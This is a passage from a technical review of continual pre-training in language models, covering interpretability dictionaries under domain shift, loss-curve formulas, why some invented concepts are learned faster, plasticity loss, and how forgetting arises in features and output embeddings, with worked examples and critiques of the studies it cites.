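The final reconstruction is the sum of the two dictionaries' outputs. The second dictionary had 1,024 features, about five of them active per token, and was trained on 1 billion tokens from one domain. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The loss columns show how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its hidden states.

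| Domain | Variance explained, general | With added features | Loss, general | With added features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 2.464 | 2.279 |

The added features changed the results on general text by less than 1%. By contrast, fine-tuning the whole dictionary on UN debates raised the variance explained on the debates to 0.850 but cut it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. That would be a serious problem when comparing checkpoints, because the dictionary would have lost general features that the language model might still have.

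The Russian figures show how easily a poor dictionary fit could be mistaken for learning. Qwen didn't change, yet the general dictionary explained far less of its activity on Russian than on general text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. Hidden states vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and a different kind of text makes the same model use a different set. For example, if a dictionary covers a single direction and the new text uses another at 30 degrees to it, the dictionary can capture only cos² 30°, or 75%, of the activity. Lim and colleagues corrected the mismatch by rotating the dictionary and adjusting its directions, without changing how strongly any feature activated on any input. In tests of how well the features accounted for the model's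 output, this matched or beat retraining the dictionary on the new text.

A fair comparison therefore requires running both models on both kinds of text. Suppose a frozen dictionary explains 0.72 of the variation in the base model's activations on general text and 0.57 on chemistry text, and these figures fall to 0.70 and 0.47 after continual pre-training on chemistry. Training accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.25 difference between the first figure and the last. The other 0.15 was there before training.

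Training a separate dictionary on each model wouldn't help, because so many features depend on the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B with the same text shared only 30% of their features. A crosscoder avoids this problem, but it needs enough domain text and a dictionary large enough to include rare concepts.

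### What loss curves add

Loss is much cheaper to measure than features, and researchers can record it throughout training on a real corpus. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, found a formula for the whole curve. They treat continual pre-training as a move between two other curves: the one the model would have followed if it had stayed on the old data, and the one it would have followed if it had trained on the new data from the start. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

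L = L₀ + A(S_old + S_new)^−α − C₁D_old − C₂D_new + B[1 − (1 + E·S_new)^−β]

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so it grows with the length of training and the size of the updates. D measures the effect of lowering the learning rate, an effect that builds up over the steps after each reduction. "Old" and "new" refer to the two stages of training. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit separately for loss on general text and loss on domain text.

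The last term is the effect of the new data, and the terms before it describe training without a change of data. The last term starts at zero and levels off at B, which is positive for general text, where the loss rises, and negative for domain text, where it falls. For example, if B = −0.5, E = 100, β = 0.5 and the learning rate is constant at 0.0002, then after 1,000 steps S_new is 0.2 and the new data have lowered the domain loss by 0.39. Over the next 1,000 steps, they lower it by only 0.03.

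The team tested the formula on models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The models trained first on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then on either the Knowledge Pile or legal text, with 4 million tokens per step. The legal runs had 40,000 steps on FineWeb followed by 10,000 on legal text, or about 160 billion and 40 billion tokens. In one comparison of possible formulas, this one accounted for 99.4% of the variation in general loss and 99.9% of the variation in domain loss. It also predicted later losses for Llama 3.2 1B on legal text, with another web collection used in place of Llama's unpublished training data.

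The formula shows that lowering the learning rate can reduce the loss even if the data stay the same, because the weights jump around less from step to step. An improvement near the end of training, when developers usually lower the learning rate, may therefore not mean that the model has just learned new concepts.

Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, kept the learning rate constant, which removes that complication. The study trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of US company filings, such as annual reports. The filings covered ten years and 1,000 companies, and the models went through them once. Ponnock measured loss on separate samples of 4 million tokens, using filings to track progress and Wikipedia to track stability.

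For both models, the loss on filings fell most in the first 200 million tokens and began to flatten after about 250 million. The larger model had the lower loss throughout. The loss on Wikipedia varied by only about 0.01, so by this measure the models forgot almost nothing. Ponnock fitted a power law to the filing losses, found a shallow slope, and suggests that filings are easy to learn because they follow regular conventions. The slope alone can't establish this, because the updates were small and Llama may already have trained on similar filings, which would also leave little room for improvement. The estimate that models with 32 or 70 billion parameters would need several billion tokens is even more speculative because it extrapolates from two small models.

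Neither study tested the models' knowledge of law or finance. Domain loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens in a company filing depend on grammar, layout and stock phrases. The average can therefore improve while the model gets worse at predicting the tokens that require domain knowledge. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, for example, only 20 might require knowledge of a new accounting rule. If the loss rises by 0.39 on each of those 20 and falls by 0.11 on each of the other 980, the average still falls by 0.10.

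Wang and colleagues could predict the loss on several other collections, including scientific papers, books and programming questions, as a weighted sum of the general loss and the domain loss. If two numbers are enough to track such different kinds of text, the loss curves mostly reflect how similar the texts are overall. They can't show whether a model has learned about contracts or patents.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where knowledge improves but the loss on the correct answer does not. *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (2025) continued training language models on English and Japanese biomedical papers and tested them on facts from those papers. As the models overfitted the training text, the loss on correct answers did not grow as rapidly as it did elsewhere, an effect the study calls loss shielding. For instance, if the loss rises from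 3.0 to 3.2 for the correct answer and from 3.0 to 4.0 for a wrong one, the model now gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, although a lower probability than before.

Losses on individual examples are more informative than the average loss. Bayazit and colleagues cite POLCA, a method that analyses patterns in training loss to find hidden transitions among examples that involve similar concepts. On a medical corpus, it might reveal that sentences about one class of drug suddenly became easier to predict while the average loss barely changed. Researchers would then know which checkpoints to compare, but they would still need to study features or circuits to find out what had changed inside the model.

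## Why are some concepts learned more easily than others?

FICO, the dataset of invented concepts, gives every triple the same number of training sentences, yet Yao and colleagues found that learning degree (the rise in the correct answer's logit) varied widely across 500 concepts. Even among the fifth of concepts with the highest learning degrees in GPT-2 Large, the final logits ranged from about 18 to 24. Concepts with denser circuits tended to have higher learning degrees in all four models, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.45. But even the highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, and it doesn't explain why some concepts have denser circuits. To find causes, researchers have to change what a model already knows, what it trains on, or the order of training.

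### Known subjects and frequent facts

Ou and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people and of real celebrities with invented attributes. The celebrities' names had very probably appeared in the models' original training data, but the facts about them were as new as those about the invented people. The models learned the facts about celebrities better. This gap appeared both in the circuits alone and in the whole model, and it persisted during training, although the team doesn't quantify it.

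Ou and colleagues conclude that models acquire new knowledge more efficiently when it relates to knowledge they already have. If a model already represents a person, training only has to add one more property to that representation. Old knowledge could also interfere, since a celebrity's real birthplace competes with the invented one in the training data, but this evidently didn't cancel the advantage.

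The names might explain part of the gap. The team built the invented names by combining first, middle and last names from fixed lists, so many invented people share part of their name with others. Celebrities' names may be easier to tell apart. A cleaner test would first teach the model some facts about half of the invented people, then compare how well it learns new facts about each half.

Frequency also mattered: the models did worst on people who appeared once in the training data, better on those who appeared two to five times, and best on those who appeared more often, up to 27 times. However, part of this effect came from variety in wording, because each biography's sentences were drawn at random from 50 templates per attribute. Someone with one biography had only one wording of each fact, repeated in every epoch, while someone with 27 biographies had about 21 different wordings on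 average.

Common subjects can also help a model learn about rare ones. Zucchet and colleagues tested this in small models trained from scratch, making each person's chance of appearing proportional to

1 / rank^α

With α = 0, everyone appears equally often. With α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 5 times as often as the tenth most common and 126 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau before the model began to learn facts about individuals was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. As in the warm-up experiment, the model can probably form its attention routes by learning about the common people and then use them for everyone.

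Training on some people more often than others helps a model form mechanisms for recalling facts early on, but the model later sees the less common people too rarely to learn much about them. An uneven mix therefore helped most when there were many people or little training time. A pretrained model already has many of these mechanisms, so common subjects probably help less in continual pre-training, while rare facts remain slow to learn.

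### Varied wording and synthetic text

Allen-Zhu and Li provide the classic evidence that variety helps. They found that a model could rarely answer questions about people unless its training data reworded each biography. Rewording probably helps because it changes which words reliably come before the answer.

If the only text about the dorvin, an invented bird, is "The dorvin hunts along cold coasts and lives in caves," the words "cold coasts" predict "caves" as well as the name does. A model can therefore lower its loss by linking caves to coasts, but a model that does this will fail on a question that mentions only the dorvin. If ten texts state the facts in different words and orders, the name may be the only cue they all share. Updates that link the name to caves then add up across the texts, while those that link other words to caves mostly don't.

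Training on the same text repeatedly can add little. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six models on web pages from after each model's cut-off date. They trained one copy of Gemma 3 1B on 6 billion tokens of high-quality pages once, and another copy on the same pages about seven times. The two copies had identical scores on questions drawn from the news.

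This is a problem for small specialist corpora, which may state each fact only once or twice. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes standard continual pre-training as ineffective on such corpora and proposes generating a larger, more varied corpus from the same documents. One such method, EntiGraph, has a language model identify the entities in a document and write new texts about how they relate. A document with 20 entities has 190 possible pairs, so the method can keep producing new contexts for a fact long after simple paraphrases have become repetitive. *SPA* (2026) also expands a small corpus before training, using only the documents and no information about the test questions.

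*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) applies the idea to 178 official clinical guidelines. Four language models rewrote them in three formats, including paraphrases and encyclopedia-style articles, expanding 5.4 million tokens to about 70 million across 17,800 documents. The new documents average about 3,900 tokens, versus 30,000 for the original guidelines, so each one must either condense its guideline heavily or cover only part of it. Covering all the details in several forms would therefore take many documents per guideline.

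The same approach works on a much larger scale. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite two collections of Portuguese web text in four styles, including simplified text and questions and answers. This expanded each collection from 10 billion to about 30 billion tokens.

Besides adding variety, questions and answers may help a model learn to use what it has stored, as *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests. The paper cites an argument that frontier models are limited more by recall than by storage. This would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's result, in which the model also failed to retrieve what it had stored.

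In work on initial pre-training, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that the benefit of rewriting text with more varied prompts levels off at about 20 billion tokens. Rewriting also enlarges the corpus, which means more training, and the rewriting model may introduce facts or errors of its own. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers need to compare training on the synthetic text with training on repeated copies of the original for the same number of tokens, and check the synthetic text for added facts.

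### Similar concepts trained together

Although known subjects may make new facts easier to learn, Yao and colleagues found that similar concepts hinder each other's learning when all of them are new. For each target concept, they joined its facts into one text, converted the text to a vector with an embedding model, and ranked all other concepts by how similar their vectors were to the target's. They then trained the target together with the 100 most similar concepts, 100 from the middle of the ranking, or the 100 least similar.

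The table shows the average probability of the correct ending for the target concepts after training.

| Model | Most related | Middle | Least related | Gap between least and most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.184 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 | 0.074 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, groups of 100 | 0.851 | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
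| LLaMA 3.1 8B, groups of 20 | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 | 0.108 |

The two rows for the 8B model use different group sizes. With groups of 100 concepts, the gap almost disappeared. The team then used only the 20 concepts at each position in the ranking and repeated their sentences to keep the amount of training data the same. Yao and colleagues' main comparison lists the figures from the last row beside those of the other models, apparently without mentioning the smaller groups. When every model is tested under the same conditions, the gap shrinks from 0.184 in GPT-2 Large to 0.016 in the 8B model.

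Yao and colleagues attribute the small gap to a ceiling effect, meaning the task was too easy for the larger model to show a difference. This may be right, but the model reached 0.889 in the other setting, so 0.867 can't be a fixed upper limit. The three model families also differ in more than size, so the trend doesn't prove that larger models have less interference.

In the 8B model's learning curves with groups of 20, the gap in logits opened early, was widest midway through training and then narrowed. The gap followed the same pattern in Qwen3 4B. The team concludes that interference in the 8B model mainly slows learning and has less effect on the final level. Still, a difference of 0.108 in probability remained when training stopped, and only longer training could show whether it would close.

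**Is it just shared words?** Similar concepts often have the same properties, so their training sentences contain the same words. In the original GPT-2 Large experiment, the most related concepts covered 19.3% of the target's object phrases, compared with 0.3% for the least related. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a control with 100 target concepts, each trained alongside 75 others. All three conditions had the same mix of relation types:

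- related concepts, with shared objects allowed
- related concepts that shared no objects, or content words from objects, with the target
- unrelated concepts that shared none either

When target concepts shared no objects with the concepts trained alongside them, the probability of the correct answer was 11.6 percentage points lower if those other concepts were related to the target than if they were unrelated. This effect appeared in 79% of the targets. Allowing related concepts to share objects with the target raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.2 points.

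This is good evidence that similarity of meaning causes interference. Yao and colleagues estimate that it explains about 60% of the original gap, but that figure comes from comparing two experiments that used different groups of concepts. The control also doesn't account for the concepts' invented names. If GPT-5 happened to give similar concepts similar names, the model would have had more trouble telling them apart.

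A simplified calculation shows how both effects could arise. Suppose a model is learning that dorvins live in caves and that pelks, another invented bird, live in trees. A training step on the dorvin sentence moves the output embedding of "cave" toward the dorvin's hidden state:

change in γ(cave) = η · h(dorvin)

where η is the size of the step. The logit for "cave" after "pelk" then changes by η · h(dorvin) · h(pelk). If the two hidden states have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, this is 90% of the rise for the dorvin. With a similarity of 0.1, it is only 10%.

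This makes "cave", a wrong answer, more probable for the pelk. A training step on the pelk sentence lowers the probability of "cave", which undoes some of what the model learned about the dorvin. If pelks also lived in caves, training on each sentence would help with the other, as shared objects did in the control. Real training also changes the hidden states, so a model can gradually separate the two birds. That would take time, which may be why the gap narrows later in training.

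For highly related pairs of concepts, the Jaccard similarity between the two concepts' circuits clustered around a moderate value, while for other pairs it was lower and more scattered. Yao and colleagues suggest that related concepts compete for the same components, but overlap alone can't distinguish competition from useful sharing. Changing the shared edges during training and measuring the effect on both concepts would be a more direct test.

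### Which kind of knowledge comes first?

Besides interference, Yao and colleagues studied whether learning one kind of fact about a concept makes it easier to learn another kind. They used the five kinds of knowledge in FICO.

They first trained a model on a source type S, such as categories, and then on a target type T, such as synonyms and antonyms. A comparison model trained for the same number of steps on biographies before moving on to T. The transferability from S to T is

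T(S → T) = (logit after S, then T − logit after biographies, then T) / |logit after biographies, then T|

If the correct answers have an average logit of 10 after biographies and 12 after the source type, transferability is 0.2, or 20%.

Training on categories produced a 63.74% gain on synonyms and antonyms. Training on properties and uses also helped considerably with both categories and synonyms, but training on either of those helped much less with properties and uses. Training on most other types of knowledge helped little with parts. The team suggests that properties and uses provide a foundation for more abstract relations, so a model that already links a dorvin to wings and diving has some basis for learning that it is a bird.

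The percentages are hard to interpret because logits have no natural zero. If the average logits are 10 and 16.374, the transferability is 63.74%. Adding 10 to every logit would cut the transferability to about 32% without changing any of the model's answers. Comparing log-probabilities would avoid this problem.

The biographies are also a weak baseline for this purpose because they contain no conceptual knowledge, whereas the source type describes the same invented concepts as the target type. Some of the gain could therefore come from familiarity with the names or sentence style. Training on the source type for a different set of concepts would show how much. Familiarity alone wouldn't easily explain the asymmetry between types, but differences in how many concepts each type covers might.

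The team extracted a circuit for the target type from both final models to see what the earlier training had changed. They call the Jaccard similarity of the two circuits "convergence". Across the 20 ordered pairs of knowledge types in GPT-2 Large, convergence and transferability had a correlation of −0.76, so the more the earlier training helped, the less the circuit tended to resemble the one that formed after training on biographies.

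This suggests that useful earlier knowledge leads the model to a different computation, rather than just helping it learn the usual one faster. But the 20 pairs aren't independent, because the four pairs for each target share a comparison model. Noise in the extraction and differences in circuit size could also lower the similarity.

### Can relatedness both help and hurt?

These results could differ because related knowledge helps when the model already has it but interferes when the model has to learn it at the same time as the new concept. A model that already represents birds well can build on a fairly stable representation when it learns a new fact about a dorvin. If a hundred birdlike concepts are all new at once, the model has to separate them while the components they share are still changing.

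However, the experiments differ in subject as well as timing. The experiments on celebrities and knowledge types involved more facts about the same person or concept, while the interference experiment involved different concepts with similar properties.

| | Related knowledge comes first | Related knowledge comes at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **About the same subject** | Helps | Not compared |
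| **About similar subjects** | Some evidence that it helps | Hurts |

The evidence in the lower left cell comes from Zucchet and colleagues, whose models learned each new group of invented people more easily than the last. But all the groups had the same format, and the team didn't compare more similar people with less similar ones, so the benefit may reflect better retrieval in general.

A direct test would use the same target and related concepts in every comparison. One model would train on the related concepts before the target concepts, and another would train on both together. Two matching runs would replace the related concepts with unrelated ones. Researchers would also have to test the related concepts at the end, because training in sequence might protect the target concepts only by letting them overwrite the related ones, and scores for the target concepts alone would not show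 this.

The practical advice is still tentative. Yao and colleagues suggest putting concepts with similar circuits in different batches and teaching the most transferable kinds of knowledge first. Ou and colleagues recommend arranging new data to resemble the structure of the original corpus. Neither team tested its proposal on a real domain corpus.

### How the base model's training affects later learning

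The same new text can have different effects on two base models, even if they have the same architecture. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared earlier and later checkpoints from the initial pre-training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the later checkpoints were worse at learning new facts.

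The team links this to how broadly a model uses its feed-forward layers. Kim and colleagues averaged the absolute strength of each value vector's activation over a sample of the original training text and divided it by the layer's total. Knowledge entropy is then

H = −Σₗ Σᵢ pₗᵢ ln pₗᵢ

where pₗᵢ is the share of value i in layer l. If 1,000 values are equally active, the layer's entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If all the activity is spread evenly over only 100 of them, it is about 4.6. Unlike circuit entropy, which measures the edges used for one task, this is a property of the whole model on general text.

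Knowledge entropy fell throughout pre-training in every layer of both models, and it fell most in the last layer. Kim and colleagues then continued training from different checkpoints on biomedical abstracts, mixing in 130 paragraphs about fictional entities ten times each. They tested the models with 1,950 unfinished sentences about those entities. The correlation between a checkpoint's knowledge entropy and its improvement on these sentences was 0.94. Checkpoints from about halfway through pre-training had the best overall results after this training, because the earliest ones learned readily but had weaker language skills.

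A high correlation between two things that both change steadily over one training run is not strong evidence of a cause. The original learning rate was also falling during this time, so the late checkpoints differed in that respect too. The team therefore tried to make the final checkpoint use more of its values. They took the less active half of the values in each layer and multiplied the corresponding keys by

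u = q × (layer's mean strength / value's own strength)

With q = 1, a value with a strength of 0.02 in a layer with a mean of 0.10 gets a multiplier of 5. Setting q to 1 or above generally improved learning, and setting it to 0.5 made it worse. This supports a causal role for inactive values. But the modified model still learned less than a real mid-training checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy, so other changes must matter too.

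Later work confirms that long training can reduce a model's ability to learn, often called its plasticity, but it complicates the explanation. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found lower fine-tuning performance in 1-billion-parameter models after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training. There was no consistent sign of this in 7-billion-parameter models after 2 trillion tokens, according to Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*

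Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied how many rounds of next-token training affect a model's ability to learn a new language. They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. At intervals they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which wasn't in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, more training on the other languages usually helped the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually it made them slower to learn it.

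Larger models reached this point later. The team fitted the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token rounds before the decline. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives about 360 rounds, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling the size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. These are extrapolations from much smaller models, and the fit has visible outliers. The effects were also small, with the 314-million-parameter model first improving by a little over 1.5%.

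The decline also occurred in three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language weren't necessary for it. Inactive units didn't fully explain it either. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the feed-forward units in one layer became nearly inactive, which resembles the falling knowledge entropy in OLMo. But in the 12-million-parameter model, learning kept getting worse even though the share of inactive units stopped rising.

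Evidence from larger models and real updates is mixed. In the study of recent web pages, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 1B improved most on questions about events after their cut-off dates. Their macro-F1 scores, which weight each answer class equally, rose by 0.09 and 0.07. The more heavily trained Llama models gained less, and the smallest of them lost a little. Öncel and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between these gains and original training tokens per parameter. They describe the pattern as only correlative, and with six models it could easily be chance.

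The pattern also depends on the type of question. On multiple-choice questions about new events, Llama 3.2 3B, which had up to about 3,000 training tokens per parameter, had the largest accuracy gain, at 6.4 percentage points. OLMo 2 7B, with about 600 tokens per parameter, gained 5.8 points. On true-or-false questions, OLMo 2 7B improved more on old events (16.7 points) than on new ones (12.2). The recent pages included many older pages that had been revisited, which may have refreshed the model's knowledge, but it may also have become better at answering true-or-false questions.

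Developers may be able to preserve a model's plasticity by changing how it is pre-trained. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In OLMo 2 1B models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pre-training, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Whether the higher setting would also help a model learn new concepts from plain text remains to be tested.

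## What changes inside the model when old knowledge is lost?

Learning a new concept changes weights that the model also uses for older ones. If the model then scores lower on an old fact, the fact's representation may have weakened or become mixed up with others, or later layers may no longer use it correctly. Masip and colleagues separate these possibilities with a geometric account in which training can either rotate a feature's vector or change its length.

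### Overlap, fading and misreading

Overlap increases when a feature's vector turns towards another feature's, so that reading one picks up more of the other. Fading means the vector gets shorter. Misreading happens when the vector moves but later layers still read along the old direction.

Suppose a later layer detects birds by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a "reader" vector. The reader and the bird feature both have length 1 and point in the same direction. If the feature rotates by 60 degrees and the reader doesn't change, the dot product falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the model represents birds as strongly as before.

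Overlap and fading reduce a feature's allocated capacity, which measures how far the feature has a direction to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the feature's vector, and the sum runs over all the features in the layer, including feature i. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have a dot product of 0.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If training halves the length of one vector, its dot products with itself and with the other vector both fall to 0.25. That feature's capacity is then 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.0625), or 0.5.

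This raises the other feature's capacity to 0.94. A feature can therefore lose capacity just because an overlapping neighbour has grown. A feature at right angles to all the others has no overlap, so its capacity stays at 1 whatever its length, until it disappears completely.

According to Masip and colleagues, later layers can't restore a feature's lost capacity, but they can in principle learn to read the feature correctly again by adjusting to its new direction.

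### When new training damages an old feature

To find out when this damage occurs, Masip and colleagues analysed a toy model in which a single reader w combines all the features to predict a number. When the model trains on a new task by gradient descent, each feature vector changes on average by

Δφᵢ = −η (u₁sᵢ₁ + u₂sᵢ₂ + … − βᵢ) w

where η is the step size and uⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the reader relies on feature j. The term sᵢⱼ is the average product of the strengths of features i and j in the new data, so it is zero if the two are never active together. βᵢ is the average product of feature i's strength and the correct answer, which shows how well the feature predicts that answer.

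The simplest case has a single feature, which the reader uses with u = 1. The feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is active.

| The feature in the new task | s | β | Change in its vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never active | 0 | 0 | None |
| Active, and predicts what the reader expects | 1 | 1 | None |
| Active, but says nothing about the answer | 1 | 0 | −ηw |
| Active, and predicts the opposite | 1 | −1 | −2ηw |

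Old knowledge is safest when a new task uses completely different features, because the old ones then receive no gradient, though weight decay can still shrink them. Forgetting is worst when the new task activates the old features but requires them to represent something else. This could explain why earlier studies found the most forgetting between tasks of intermediate similarity, since very similar tasks use the same features in the same way and very different tasks use separate features.

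Simulations with five tasks in a row matched these predictions. The toy model forgot most when every feature was active in all the tasks but useful in only one. Adding readers increased the damage, because a reader leaves a feature undamaged only if the two are at right angles. Adding layers also increased it, and deep models forgot something even when the tasks shared no features.

A language model looks like a difficult case by these standards. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, has 151,936 output embeddings but a final hidden state of only 896 dimensions, so a feature can hardly be at right angles to every embedding. But the toy model uses a squared error and assumes that training can move each feature vector directly. With a language model's softmax loss, the push from an absent answer is proportional to the probability the model gives it, which is usually tiny. Masip and colleagues therefore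 suggest that this loss may cause milder forgetting.

### What happens in trained networks

For its practical demonstration, the team used a vision transformer, which classifies images. The model learned the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset in five tasks of two classes each, with a separate output layer for each task. The team then used a crosscoder to track each task's five most important features in the layer before the output.

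Accuracy on each task fell as the model learned later ones. Overlap between the features stayed fairly stable, but their vectors became shorter. To test whether the output layers no longer matched the features' directions, the researchers built new layers from the current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly with the others, so the shortening of the vectors seems to have caused most of the loss.

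The result may not hold in other settings. In a second version, all the tasks shared one output layer, as they do in a language model, and the features overlapped more. Two earlier layers of the first model gained capacity during training. Crosscoders can also exaggerate fading if a sparsity penalty shortens weak directions.

No published study seems to have measured overlap, fading and misreading together in a language model during continual pre-training. The closest causal evidence comes from *task* fine-tuning. *From Weights to Features* trained an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on eight tasks in turn, including summarisation, arithmetic and code completion. Afterwards, the model retained on average 69% of the score it had reached just after learning each task. When the researchers stored some examples from earlier tasks and penalised changes in the features of those examples, it retained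 97%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same method raised retention from 92% to 98%.

Keeping features in place evidently prevents a lot of forgetting. However, a penalty on every feature also keeps the whole hidden state roughly in place, so we can't tell from the improvement which kind of damage the penalty prevented. Comparing feature protection with weight protection gives more specific evidence. When the researchers protected the weights that mattered most to one task, they constrained the features of other tasks 91–96% as much as the features they meant to protect. Protecting features directly reduced this to 43–61%. Individual weights thus seem to serve many features at once, which helps explain how training on one subject can disturb another.

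Some features are also more vulnerable than others. The formula for allocated capacity is equivalent to

C = length² / (length² + overlap)

where "overlap" is the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto this feature's direction. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, measured these same two quantities in a small network that learned a series of artificial tasks with some replay of old examples. Features lost strength fastest when they were both weak and heavily overlapped, especially soon after the network first encountered them. Strong features often survived considerable overlap.

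If language models behave the same way, a concept that a model has only just learned is more likely to be lost than one it has known since initial pre-training. Model size may also matter, since *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that learning without forgetting requires sufficient capacity. But most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and it estimated capacity from model size and pre-training loss, which are very different from the geometric measure.

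Feature damage may also come relatively late. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on French and English, then on only one of them. The models quickly became worse at the other language, but at first informative context still helped them as much in French as in English. This benefit disappeared only later, when the representations began to deteriorate. The early loss must therefore have another source, possibly the output layer.

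### Output embeddings of tokens that stop appearing

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the source of forgetting by freezing one group of weights at a time. They trained five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text, without replay. They divided each model into input embeddings, output embeddings and the body (everything in between), then grouped the weights in each part by typical gradient size. If freezing a group reduced the rise in loss on English text and code, that group had contributed to forgetting.

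Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31–51% of forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as they did without freezing. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference. The table compares freezing the output embeddings with freezing whichever group of weights in the body prevented the most forgetting.

| Model | Forgetting prevented, output embeddings | Forgetting prevented, body | Korean learning lost by freezing that body group |
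| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 410M | 31% | 56% | 41% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 34% | 44% | 24% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37% | 57% | 14% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 31% | 37% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 27% | 36% |

In four of the five models, freezing part of the body prevented more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did. The data therefore don't support locating forgetting in the output embeddings alone, as the paper's subtitle does. Unlike the other parts, the output embeddings didn't need to change for the model to learn Korean. The percentages don't add up to 100 because a change in one part of the network affects the others.

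The number of frozen weights can't explain the effect of the output embeddings. When Han and colleagues froze the same number of body weights, starting with those that had the smallest gradients, they prevented only 0.4–12% of forgetting. Qwen uses the same table for its input and output embeddings, so its figure of 51% covers both.

These groups depend on gradient size, so the team needed another experiment to link the damage to rare tokens. They froze the output embedding of every token that was the correct next token fewer than 1,000 times in the Korean data. This prevented 38–71% of forgetting in the same five models.

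Vocabulary deficiency is the share of positions in the old test text whose correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia, it was 34% when the new data was mathematical text, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Forgetting increased in the same order. In Pythia 410M, the average loss on old text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean.

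Forgetting increases far more from code to Korean than vocabulary deficiency does, partly because the Korean runs used a higher learning rate, which roughly quadrupled forgetting in this model. Dividing the Korean score of 0.66 by four to adjust for this gives about 0.16, still the highest of the three.

The experiments that froze groups of weights covered only Korean. For code and mathematics, a change to the optimiser that slows the drift of these embeddings prevented between 25% and 73% of forgetting, so the same embeddings probably matter there too.

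### Why absent tokens keep moving

At every position in the training text, the softmax loss raises the logit of the correct token and lowers all the others. For a token t that is not the correct one, the basic update to its output embedding is

change in γ(t) = −η · pₜ · h

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives the token and h is the hidden state. The English word "cave" might never be the correct next token in a Korean corpus. Each training step then pushes its embedding slightly away from the current hidden state, and no step ever pulls it back. The embedding of a Korean token receives pushes too, but also a pull each time that token is the right answer. Input embeddings avoid this problem because they change only when their token occurs in the text. In the four models with separate input and output embeddings, between 35% and 51% of the input-embedding weights never received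 any gradient.

Since pₜ is tiny, one would expect the embedding of "cave" to move very little. But these models trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient:

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is always g, then m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so m/√v is 1 or −1 and the size of the step is close to η.

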